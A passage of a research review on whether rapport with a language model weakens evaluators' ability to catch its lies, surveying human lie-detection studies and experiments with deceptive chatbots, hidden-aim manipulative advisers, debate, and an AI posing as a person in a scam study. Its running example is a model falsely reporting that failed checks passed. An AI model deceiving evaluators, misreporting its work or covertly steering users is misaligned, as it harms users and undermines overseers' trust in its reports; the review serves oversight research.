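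The mechanism should carry over to language models fairly well, because it requires only that the speaker's account depends on what the speaker thinks the questioner knows, without any need for nerves or mental strain. Our tester could ask the model how it ran the checks, then how many finished and how long they took, and only then paste in the log. The method fails if the model can already read the log or the tester has hinted at what it contains.

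Unlike a detective, the tester can also copy the conversation up to her first question and continue it in two sets of fresh sessions, showing the log at the start in one set and at the end in the other. If the model admits the failed checks whenever it has seen the log and reports success whenever it hasn't, its account depends on what she can prove. That still might not be deception, since a model without the log may be guessing. She would also need Shkolnikov's comparison to see whether the errors mostly favor the model.

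### Questions that are hard to prepare for

Liars often rehearse, so Vrij, Granhag and Porter recommend asking questions that a liar won't expect. If a man is likely to say he was at the gym, the interviewer can ask about the particular time he was there. A truthful man can answer from memory, while a liar has to invent something on the spot that fits the rest of his story.

They also recommend making the interview more mentally demanding, on the grounds that lying usually takes more effort than telling the truth and so leaves less capacity for a second task. Interviewers can ask people to tell their story in reverse order or to maintain eye contact throughout. For lies about opinions, Vrij, Granhag and Porter suggest a "devil's advocate" method, in which people first argue for the view they claim to hold and then against it. People find it easier to produce arguments for what they really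 believe, so someone faking an opinion may argue better against it than for it.

These methods produce modest results on average. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of the "cognitive approach", which combines added mental load, unexpected questions and encouragement to say more. The meta-analysis estimated accuracy at 60%. After correction for publication bias (journals publish successful experiments more readily than failures), the estimate fell to 55%, only one point above the average for people who use no special method.

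Imposing mental load is the least promising of these methods for questioning a language model. A model can recite events in reverse or argue either side of a question without the strain a person would feel. Limiting a model's reasoning might still hinder lying more than telling the truth, since models wrote more reasoning text when told to lie. However, that is weak evidence about lies that models tell without being instructed to.

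Unexpected questions could still be useful, for a different reason. A model can improvise without rehearsal, but its answers may differ each time. The tester can make twenty copies of the conversation and ask in each one which check took longest, or which ran second to last. A human suspect asked the same question twenty times can remember his first answer and repeat it, but each copy of the conversation lacks the answers given in the others.

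If the twenty answers disagree, the model probably isn't reading them from a record. The answers are then unreliable, but the disagreement doesn't show whether the model meant to deceive, because an honest model that has lost track of its work could produce it too. Agreement is harder to interpret. The copies may agree because the answer is true, because they all follow an earlier false statement in the conversation, or because training has made the same falsehood likely every time. Repeated questioning is therefore better at exposing improvised stories than consistent ones.

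### Details, and whether anyone can check them

Vrij and others have found that truthful accounts of past events contain more detail than invented ones, and more that an investigator could verify, such as a card payment, a phone call or a named witness. A liar needs detail to sound convincing, but each checkable detail could expose him.

Verschuere and colleagues turned this into a simple rule for untrained people, which is to judge only how detailed a statement is. They argue that people do badly at lie detection because most cues are nearly worthless and combining many of them adds noise. In their first study, 39 students read alibis from people who had either stolen an exam paper or spent 15 minutes on campus. Students who rated truthfulness in their own way couldn't tell the true alibis from the false ones. Those who rated only how verifiable the alibis were gave clearly higher ratings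 to the true ones, although nobody had told them that lying was involved.

Eight further studies gave results in the same direction. In the most realistic one, four interviewers questioned 44 people, rated the detail in each account from 0 to 10, and judged any account that scored 6 or more truthful. They correctly classified 91% of the truthful accounts and 67% of the deceptive ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8, compared with the usual 0.24. Under this rule, they were still more likely to accept a deceptive account than to reject a truthful one.

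Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) tested the rule on new judges in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*. For one study, they chose videos in which liars looked at the interviewer and truth-tellers looked away, the reverse of what most people expect.

| Study | Accuracy with one cue | Accuracy in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, verifiable details | 69–70% | 50–52% (any cues) |
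| Verschuere and colleagues, amount of detail | 65–67% | 50–52% (any cues) |
| Verschuere and colleagues, Study 8 | 58.9% | 54.3% (four cues) |
| Verschuere and colleagues, Study 9 | 66.4% | 59.1% (several cues) |
| Lob and colleagues, text and video | 60.9% | 52.6% (any cues) |
| Lob and colleagues, ordinary gaze | 83.5% | 57.1% (any cues) |
| Lob and colleagues, misleading gaze | 59.5% | 56.8% (any cues) |

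In the first two rows, Verschuere's team averaged many readers' ratings of each statement and classified the statement by that average, which removes much of the error a single reader would make. The other rows give the average accuracy of individual judges, and most of those figures are lower. The effect also shrank when Lob and colleagues reused some of the recordings from the interview study. The original interviewers were right 79% of the time, but new judges who applied the same rule to twelve of the accounts were right only 61% of the time.

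The rule's advantage seems to have disappeared when speakers' gaze was misleading. This may be because a speaker's manner can influence people even when they are trying to ignore it. But the rule might have done worse in those videos whatever the speakers did with their eyes, because the cue it relies on was weaker. In the ordinary set, a word-counting program found about 134 relevant details in the average true account and 41 in the average false one, compared with 121 and 73 in the misleading set. A follow-up with 144 people used the same materials, so it can't show which explanation is right.

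Several of these samples are small, and the misleading set contained only eight videos. The evidence for detail as a cue is stronger. Lob and colleagues cite simulations by Timothy Luke indicating that publication bias and small samples had inflated the apparent value of nearly every cue to deception, with detail as the one exception. But Verschuere and colleagues caution that they tested the rule only on accounts of personal experience, from people who were willing and able to give specifics. Their liars were also following instructions, and a liar with more at stake might add detail on purpose.

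That last caution matters most for AI, because a model can produce a page of times, file names and figures as easily as a single sentence, whether or not the details are real.

Verifiable details are still useful if the tester checks them. The readers in Verschuere's studies judged only whether a statement looked checkable, which worked because human liars tend to avoid checkable details. A model may not avoid them, and that could help the tester, because a false report full of specifics gives her more to compare with the log. She should ask for file names and run times so that she can look them up, and should not trust a report more just because it includes them.

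The single-cue method might also limit the influence of rapport. A tester who decides in advance to judge a report only by whether its figures match the log is less likely to be swayed by how much she enjoyed the conversation. None of these experiments tested this, because the judges had no relationship with the speakers.

### How people discover real lies

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching or questioning the liar. In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they found out. Most had learned of it from other people, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with something they already knew, often days or months later. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, report that across four such studies, 82% of the clues people mentioned came from sources other than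 the liar's behaviour. One later study did not find this pattern.

People asked to recall an old lie may be more likely to remember a dramatic one, so Sánchez and colleagues asked 25 Spanish students to report each lie soon after they detected it, over ten weeks. The students reported 67 lies. In 41 cases (61%), they had suspected nothing before they discovered the lie. Of the 58 clues that exposed these 41 lies, 48 had nothing to do with the speaker's behaviour. These included 22 pieces of physical or documentary evidence, 11 conflicts with what the student already knew, nine clues from other people and five confessions.

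Students who became suspicious tried 44 strategies. About a third involved the speaker's behaviour, and about half involved looking for other information. Of the 19 strategies they named as most helpful, 14 involved looking for other information. Only 43% of all the lies were discovered within ten minutes of being told.

These studies can't show what share of lies people catch, because nobody reports a lie they never discovered. They also rely on students' word that the statements were lies. But experiments in which researchers know the truth support the same conclusion. Sánchez and colleagues cite eight such experiments by Blair and others, in which judges who saw only the speaker's behaviour were right 57% of the time, and those who also had background information were right 75% of the time.

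The use of outside evidence depends least on whether the liar is a person or a model. A log that shows forty skipped checks contradicts a false report no matter who wrote the report or how pleasant the conversation was. But the chance of coming across such evidence differs. The Spanish students lived among the people who lied to them, so photographs, mutual friends and slips of the tongue kept turning up. A tester who spends one day with a model and completes her form that evening has little time to come across evidence by accident, so the evidence she finds will mostly be evidence she looked for.

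## Experiments in which people judge deceptive or persuasive AI

In a few recent experiments, people judged an AI model instead of another person. These experiments are direct evidence of how well people see through deceptive or persuasive AI, but they bear on rapport only indirectly, because researchers who measured detection didn't vary how well people got on with the model, and those who varied a model's warmth didn't have it lie.

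### Choosing between two AI suspects

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game played at an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two chatbots about a fictional incident, such as an offensive email from the festival's account, and chose which one to "shut off". One chatbot had instructions to answer truthfully. The other could lie about the facts but didn't have to, so no single trick question could expose it. Both had instructions to persuade the player to spare them.

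Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions, and neither chatbot saw the other's answers. Over three days, players chose correctly in 235 of the 415 games they finished (56.6%). Guessing would produce a score at least this far from 50% in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments of this size, so the players did detect something, though not much.

Research on human liars would predict almost exactly this score. Someone who compares two suspects and picks the more suspicious one will be right with this frequency:

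share correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ reverses the z function, converting a position on the normal curve into a proportion. The formula includes √2 because the player's suspicion of each suspect varies. Bond and DePaulo's average sensitivity of 0.24 for people judging people gives 56.7%. The match may be partly luck, since the game differed from the usual laboratory test in many ways, but it gives no reason to think that people judge chatbots more accurately than they judge strangers.

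Every player had to call one of the two chatbots a liar, so the game measures sensitivity to deception but not the threshold for saying "lie". It therefore can't show the error that rapport seems most likely to cause, which is being too reluctant to call a model a liar. A tester who judges a single model can give it the benefit of the doubt, and might do so more often after a friendly session.

Candussio and colleagues also looked at how players questioned the chatbots.

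| What the player did | Share of games | Correct when players did this | Correct in the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used all eight questions | 39% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| Accused a chatbot directly | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asked about a specific fact in the case | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| Asked a hypothetical question, such as what the other chatbot would say | 6.7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Asking more questions didn't help players, just as probing doesn't make interviewers more accurate at judging people. But players decided when to stop, so those who used all eight questions may have been the ones who found their game hardest.

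The result for accusations is more striking but less certain, because a gap at least as wide as the one in the table would occur about 6 times in 100 even if accusing a chatbot made no difference. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who made accusations had already settled on a suspect and were looking for confirmation, and that an accusation gave the chatbot a chance to deny it convincingly. Similarly, officers who watched accusatory police interviews wrongly accused more truth-tellers.

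Asking about timestamps or access logs didn't help either, but the players had no facts to compare with the answers. The incident was fictional, both chatbots knew the same case file, and there was no record outside the conversation. The game therefore tests what people can detect from the answers alone. Interviewers do well when they can compare answers with known facts, so a tester who can open a log file should do better than these players.

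The deceptive chatbot could be distinguished by its style. It used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the honest one. It also asked the player questions three times as often and gave slightly shorter answers. A simple statistical classifier that used these features identified the deceptive chatbot 75.6% of the time, a d′ of about 0.98, which is four times the players' sensitivity. Even choosing whichever chatbot wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

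That comparison is a little unfair to the players. The classifier was trained on hundreds of games labeled with the right answers, whereas players found out who was lying only after they had chosen. Its advantage resembles familiarity without rapport, because it came from many examples of how one particular speaker lies and tells the truth. This supports the idea that a tester can become more sensitive to a model's deception by studying answers she already knows to be true or false, which she wouldn't get merely by spending time with the model.

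What a tester learned from these chatbots might not apply to newer models. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models, and a newer one might lie without hedging. A tester who had learned to associate hedging with lies could also distrust an honest model when it expresses uncertainty.

The players were festival visitors of various ages, and the researchers didn't know how much they had used chatbots before. Eight short answers also leave little time for rapport to form, especially when a player divides them between two suspects. The chatbots could be chatty, and one began an answer by exclaiming that the question was interesting. But the researchers didn't vary this friendliness or ask players which chatbot they liked.

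### Advisers with a hidden aim

In other experiments, people asked an AI model for advice without knowing that it had an aim of its own. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One group discussed the decisions with a neutral chatbot that tried to help. A second group's chatbot secretly steered them towards a harmful option, and a third group's had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

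| | Neutral chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the chatbot helpful, money | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the chatbot helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, money | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
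| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the first row, 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim. The difference between the two chatbots is large in both sets of figures.

The last two rows are this experiment's closest equivalents to a lie-catch rate and a false-alarm rate. Most people whose adviser was working against them didn't mention it. In the money decisions, though, nobody suspected the neutral chatbot, so the few people who were suspicious were right. This is roughly what Levine's truth-default theory predicts for listeners who haven't been asked about honesty. The result is weaker evidence about red-teamers, who are looking for deception.

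In the same experiment, the chatbot with tactics most often tried to make people feel good, doing so in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8% of those about money. It seldom used guilt. It steered no more people than the chatbot with only a hidden aim, and in the money decisions more of its users noticed that something was wrong. This suggests that pleasantness didn't hide its motive. But the chatbot also used other tactics, including diversion and false urgency, so the result can't show the effect of pleasantness alone.

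Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied opinions rather than decisions. They had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o and rate a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after. For example, someone who asked whether to start investing rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. GPT-4o had a hidden harmful aim in some conversations, a hidden benevolent aim in others, and no hidden aim in the rest. Ratings moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction, and a harmful aim doubled the odds of a person moving towards the harmful belief.

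The researchers then ran several existing automated tests for manipulation on all the conversations. The results were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs had changed. Only an overall persuasiveness score correlated reliably with belief change, and the correlation was weak, at 0.14 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). So an automated monitor might correctly flag manipulative language in a tester's conversation without showing whether that language had affected her.

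Human readers did better at judging how strongly a chatbot pursued a hidden aim. Two trained annotators rated this on a scale from 1 to 5 in a small sample of conversations. Each type of manipulative conversation averaged between 4 and 5, while conversations without a hidden aim averaged about 1.4. The annotators had more trouble agreeing on which tactic a particular reply used. If this holds for safety tests, auditors reading a log should look for an outcome that the model keeps promoting and worry less about individual suspicious phrases. But they may not know which outcome to look for, whereas the annotators had instructions describing what to rate.

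### Warnings during the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built on this work by testing whether live warnings would protect people. They recruited 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as encouraging risky investments. All of them used the same manipulative chatbot, and 238 also saw warnings. After the chatbot's third reply, this group saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, labels showed whether a reply used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and they could open a label to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the aim behind it.

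People who saw no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, while those who saw warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Warnings also lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. The unwarned group's high trust is troubling because the chatbot was secretly trying to lead them into harm.

These warnings drew on more information than an evaluator would have, because the interface displayed the tactic and aim the chatbot had planned before each reply. Smith and colleagues had also tried labelling replies from the text alone, but two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. The 78% reduction therefore shows how well warnings can work when the model's tactic and aim are already known.

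The researchers also studied how people pushed back by sorting the 1,927 messages sent by those who received warnings. About 40% of the messages offered no resistance, although that figure includes messages sent before the warning appeared. People argued with the content of the advice about six times as often as they questioned the chatbot's motives. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but this could be because people who already found the advice convincing had little reason to resist.

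The chatbot also had instructions to back off when someone resisted. Burgoon and colleagues argue that human liars similarly use a listener's doubts to repair a story before it fails. A tester who voices her suspicion to such a model might see the pressure stop for a few replies and wrongly conclude that she had misjudged it.

### Changed beliefs and detected lies

Belief shift measures how far someone's opinion moves, not whether they judge the speaker to be honest, so the 78% reduction doesn't show that warnings made people much better at detecting deception.

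Suppose our tester's confidence in a piece of code rises from 50 to 80 during a session. Her belief shifts by 30 points whether she believed a false report that all the checks passed or the model showed her a genuine log. She might instead recognise the false report as a lie but keep her confidence at 50 because she has inspected the code herself. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about users, who can recognise manipulation and still follow the advice, or reject the advice without recognising the manipulation.

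Warnings reduced people's intention to act on the chatbot's advice, but by less than they reduced trust in its intentions. People also became about 11 points more confident in their opinions whether or not they had seen warnings, even though the beliefs of those who saw none had moved much further in the harmful direction on average.

A second problem is that nobody in the experiment talked with an honest chatbot. Warnings might have helped people tell good advisers from bad ones, or they might have made people suspicious of any adviser that carried a warning. Either effect would lower trust in a manipulative chatbot. Calculating sensitivity requires the false-alarm rate, which could only be measured with a group that saw warnings about an honest chatbot.

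*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* proposes measuring deception by belief misalignment, the distance between what the listener believes and what is true. Some earlier measures counted any change in a listener's beliefs, so correcting a mistake would score the same as creating one. In a conversation about a house for sale, belief misalignment would rise if the seller left the buyer thinking that a small house was large, even if the seller said nothing false. The measure matched people's judgements of deception better than the four alternatives tested.

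However, belief misalignment measures the damage that deception does, not whether evaluators notice it. To measure detection, researchers also have to ask evaluators whether the model was honest, for both honest and deceptive models. Shen and colleagues asked participants how manipulative their adviser had been, and some of the advisers had no hidden aim. Their data set is public, so other researchers could compare the ratings of advisers with and without a hidden aim.

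### One adviser or two opponents

A person who talks with one persuasive model has only her own doubts to weigh against its arguments. AI safety researchers have tested an alternative called debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Our tester's situation is much closer to consultancy, which researchers usually compare with debate. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge can respond.

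Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) ran influential early comparisons of debate and consultancy. Judges answered questions about stories that they could not read but the debaters could. In both studies, judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy. The debaters were people in the first study and language models in the second, and those models are now far behind the best ones.

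*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later extended the comparison to COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong opinions. The judges, who held either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease, assessed factual claims about it. The correlation between their final judgements and the truth was 0.41 after debate, compared with 0.20 after consultancy. Debate also caused fewer judges to abandon a correct belief for a false one. It helped those with mainstream views most, though it also made sceptics less overconfident.

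In the consultancy experiments, a consultant that agreed with a judge's existing belief often strengthened that belief, whether or not it was true. When the consultant disagreed, judges frequently resisted. A tester might therefore give little scrutiny to a model that tells her what she hopes to hear, such as that her team's work is ready for release, even if she feels no rapport with the model.

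*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) supports the same conclusion for human judges, as its title indicates. Its researchers assigned one debater the true statement and the other the false one, and gave each three turns of up to 100 words. Both debaters wrote at the same time, because earlier research had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. The researchers also recorded judges' prior beliefs but hid them from the debaters, so neither side could tailor its case to the judge's opinions. An evaluator who reveals her opinions while chatting with a model loses that protection.

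Like people judging a debate, RogueAI's players heard from two models, one honest and one deceptive, but neither model could read the other's answers or point out a false claim. The players had to find every contradiction themselves. In a debate, finding contradictions helps the opposing model win. This may explain why debate seems to help people more than questioning the two chatbots did in RogueAI, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

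Debate might also limit the effects of rapport, since a judge who likes one debater still hears the other argue against it, but none of these experiments tested this. Their judges were choosing correct answers, and debaters argued for false ones because the researchers had assigned them that side. A model that has deceived a tester for its own purposes may be harder to expose, particularly if the model debating it has no information about what it did.

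### Training that rewards convincing answers

Training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Wen and colleagues (2024) studied models trained with human feedback, a method that rewards answers people approve of. People with limited time were more likely to accept wrong answers from the models after this training, even though the models had become no better at the tasks. The evaluators missed more falsehoods because the answers had changed, rather than because they had become fonder of the model.

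Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. Nobody instructed the models to mislead, but if wrong answers became more convincing because convincing answers earned approval, the wrong answers served a goal in the sense Shkolnikov describes. Either way, an evaluator can rely less on her impression that an answer is sound, because training has selected for answers that give that impression.

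Training can also reduce deception. The belief misalignment study found deception in about 26% of dialogue turns when models were given apparently harmless goals. Models trained with human feedback still deceived at an average rate of 43%. When the researchers rewarded a model for leaving listeners with accurate beliefs, deception fell by 77.6% compared with other models trained to follow instructions. The listeners were language models, however, so the result doesn't show how much easier the retrained model would be for a person to judge.

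The same rewards could also encourage rapport. If people give higher ratings to models they enjoy talking with, training will tend to make models more enjoyable, whether or not they become more accurate. A pleasant manner would then be weak evidence of honesty. This is plausible, but Wen and colleagues tested whether answers convinced people, not whether people liked the model.

### Warmth, praise and claims of closeness

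The experiment that comes closest to testing rapport used a chatbot that made mistakes rather than one that lied. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three and wrong about three. Half of the participants got a neutral chatbot, and half got a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The prepared answers of the two chatbots otherwise had the same content. Participants could search the web or consult another AI at any time.

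Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). It also nearly doubled the odds that they would agree with a right one, although this effect was not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.057).

| Effect of a warm chatbot | Estimated change in odds | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with it when it was wrong | 2.1 times | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with it when it was right | 1.9 times | 0.057 |
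| Answering correctly when it was wrong | 0.7 times | 0.347 |
| Answering correctly over all six questions | 1.2 times | 0.225 |

A shift in response bias would produce this pattern. People seem to have become more willing to believe the warm chatbot, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones changed little. Overall accuracy barely changed, as in the invented example of the evaluator after friendly sessions, because the extra belief helped on some questions and hurt on others. If the same thing happened with lies, an evaluator would miss more of them when the model was friendly.

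People agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers, but the study did not establish that they answered fewer questions correctly. Each question had three wrong options, so warmth may have moved some people from one wrong answer to another. The accuracy estimate did point towards harm, and a larger study might have confirmed it.

The analysis could also have missed part of warmth's effect because the researchers controlled for people's trust in chatbots but measured that trust after the experiment. If the warm chatbot had raised trust, controlling for it would have removed that part of the effect. The experiment also compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one, since people rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66.

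Warmth didn't detectably change whether people checked the answers elsewhere, which depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 never did. People with more trust in chatbots checked less. This suggests that developers could gain more by deciding in advance which claims testers must verify than by making the model sound less friendly.

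*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a second experiment by the same researchers, which found almost the opposite effect on persuasion. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide whether an invented city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and in half of the conversations it also explained its points in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies.

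The neutral assistant, which made no personal references, was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and personal references alone each reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. Neither warmth nor personal references detectably changed how much people trusted the assistant or what they decided about the budget. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

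Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that emojis made the assistant seem less competent. Their participants were also judging an argument against expert advice, which may call for competence more than friendliness, while participants in the earlier experiment were unsure of a fact and wanted an answer. A warm manner may help a model persuade people who have little else to go on, but hinder it when they are already weighing its motives. Red-teamers usually are, so the second result may apply to them better, but no one has tested this explanation.

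The flood experiment can't measure how well people detect deception because its question was a matter of opinion, with no right answer. The assistant argued for one side, using the same arguments with everyone. Whether people changed their minds therefore doesn't show whether they detected deception.

Praise and sociability have had mixed effects in other studies. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse, and another in which warmth didn't make people more willing to accept a chatbot. They also cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained language models to sound warmer and found that this can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. An evaluator who warms to such a model could face more errors and be more likely to accept them.

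A chatbot that claims closeness can put people off. For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used a language model to write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed one kind of companionable behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings, describing emotions of its own or claiming a relationship with the user. Then 628 people in the United States, and later 3,646 people in four countries, read some of the conversations and rated the chatbot.

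On average, readers found companionable chatbots slightly less likeable than plain ones and were slightly less willing to rely on them for information. Claims of a relationship had some of the most consistent effects. Readers rated a chatbot that called the user "my darling" while answering a question lower on likeability, humanlikeness and both kinds of trust measured. They also trusted a dismissive chatbot less. In the first study, women and older readers reacted more negatively to companionable behaviour, while men showed no significant reaction.

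These readers did not take part in the conversations, which had only four to eight messages. Someone who has talked with the same model for weeks may find an endearment natural even if it sounds absurd to a stranger. If so, having a colleague read a tester's log might help, because the colleague could notice overfamiliarity that the tester no longer notices. The experiment did not test this, since it had no participants to compare with the readers. Frequent AI users also gave all the chatbots higher ratings, so professional evaluators may be less wary than the average reader.

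### What the nearest experiments lack

No known experiment varies people's rapport with a model and then measures how well they detect its lies. The closest experiments each omit at least one of these steps.

| Experiment | Varied warmth or closeness | AI tried to mislead | What people did or judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candussio and colleagues, two suspects | No | Yes | Chose the deceptive chatbot |
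| Sabour and colleagues, harmful options | Only as part of a set of tactics | Yes, in two of three groups | Made decisions, and sometimes volunteered a suspicion |
| Shen and colleagues, everyday advice | Personalisation, but not warmth | Yes, in some groups | Rated a belief before and after, then rated the adviser |
| Smith and colleagues, live warnings | No | Yes, in both groups | Rated a belief before and after, then rated the adviser |
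| Yazan and colleagues, fact questions | Yes | No, it made mistakes | Accepted or rejected right and wrong answers |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Yes | No, it argued one side | Made a decision with no right answer |
| Anthis and colleagues, simulated chats | Yes | No | Rated chatbots that other "users" had talked to |

Varying warmth changes only one part of rapport, which also involves mutual attention and coordination. An emoji or a cheerful opening line does little to create either. In the fact-question experiment, many people read the chatbot's prepared answer and chose an option without ever sending it a message. For a stronger test, researchers would have to ask people how connected they felt before telling them whether the model had deceived them, since finding out could change how they remember the conversation.

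All of these conversations were also short, and the participants were members of the public, not professional evaluators. They had no logs to consult and no experience of how the model usually fails. A trained tester might be harder to fool than a festival visitor, but she may also spend far longer with the model, and a half-hour experiment can't show whether the training or the extra time matters more.

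## Long contact with conversational AI: trials and cases

Evaluators may work with a model for days or weeks, but most laboratory conversations last minutes. A few trials have followed people through longer contact with conversational AI, and some cases involve people who test or study AI for a living. These trials and cases are direct evidence of how repeated contact changes people's feelings and beliefs about AI. They are only indirect evidence on whether rapport makes people worse at detecting deception, because none compared detection by people with more and less rapport.

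### A week with an AI posing as a person

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks winning someone's affection by text message before persuading them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model could do the trust-building. The researchers asked volunteers to exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed that both partners were people and the study was about online relationships, but one partner was an AI model. The conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, in place of a scammer's request for money.

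The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI more than the human, on a score that averaged several questionnaires (p = 0.007). The AI scored significantly higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020), but its higher score on perceived reliability could have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

More people also did what the AI asked. About 46% (roughly ten people) installed its app, and 18% (roughly four) installed the human's. But the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so some people may have preferred the productivity app. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, although their main text gives no test of it. The same 22 people received both requests, so an exact test on these counts would give a p-value below 0.05 only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

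The study has other weaknesses. Of the 32 people who started, ten withdrew, for reasons including lack of interest, so those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more than most people would. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular duties. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. Talking with it more may have led them to trust it more, or they may have talked with it more because they liked it.

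Some participants briefly suspected that their AI partner wasn't human, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One became suspicious "because of how nice and caring his answers are" and asked whether the partner was using AI to reply. The AI said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When the AI forgot someone's name or introduced itself a second time, participants accepted its apology for being forgetful.

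These people had what Levine calls triggers, but they tested their suspicion by asking the AI they suspected. Warmth was one of the triggers. It may also have made the AI's excuses easier to accept, but the study can't show whether it did because nobody had a cold AI partner for comparison.

### Why nearly everyone picked out the AI afterwards

After the week ended, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. A group of 22 people guessing at random would do that well less than once in 10,000 tries.

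Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias. Once people knew that an AI was involved, oddities they had overlooked or explained away looked like clear signs of a machine. Scam victims, too, often recognise warning signs after they learn of the deception. Hindsight may well explain why the signs seemed obvious later, but it can't by itself explain why people chose the right partner, because the researchers hadn't told them which one was the AI. The two partners must have differed in ways that people could remember or reread.

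The task had also become much easier. During the week, participants had to conclude without prompting that a pleasant new acquaintance was a machine, and saying so to a real person would have been embarrassing. Afterwards, they only had to decide which of two partners seemed more like a machine.

Strong reluctance to accuse could account for nearly all the missed detections, even if the participants had good evidence throughout. Under the formula for choosing between two suspects, getting 20 out of 22 right implies a d′ of about 1.9, eight times the average for people judging human lies. Suppose the participants were that sensitive all week, but so reluctant to accuse anyone that they would have called only one human partner in 1,000 a machine. They would then have caught the AI about 11% of the time.

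Participants may instead have consciously noticed the signs but had no reason to act on them until the researchers spoke up. The doubts that some described fit this explanation. If it is right, a warning halfway through the week would have been enough. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 20 had felt doubts earlier, and hindsight may have affected their memories.

An easier question and unused cues each explain the correct choices better than hindsight does, and both may have contributed. To separate them, researchers could warn some participants midweek and give others two human partners, which would show how often people mistakenly accuse a human. If either explanation is right, people could still tell the AI from the human after a week of friendly messages but had lacked a reason to try, which a red-teamer has from the start.

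The comparison with red-teaming is limited because the AI was lying about what it was. That kind of lie can affect the tone and content of every message, whereas a false report that all checks passed may be a single sentence that reads like a true one. Evaluators also know they are talking to an AI. The study didn't report whether participants who felt most connected to the AI were the least likely to doubt it, which would have been more direct evidence about rapport.

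### Four weeks with warmer and colder models

A much larger trial varied warmth but did not test lie detection. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot by adjusting the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship with the user, while the warmest joked, described feelings and tried to become close. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version, to personal topics or debates about government policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

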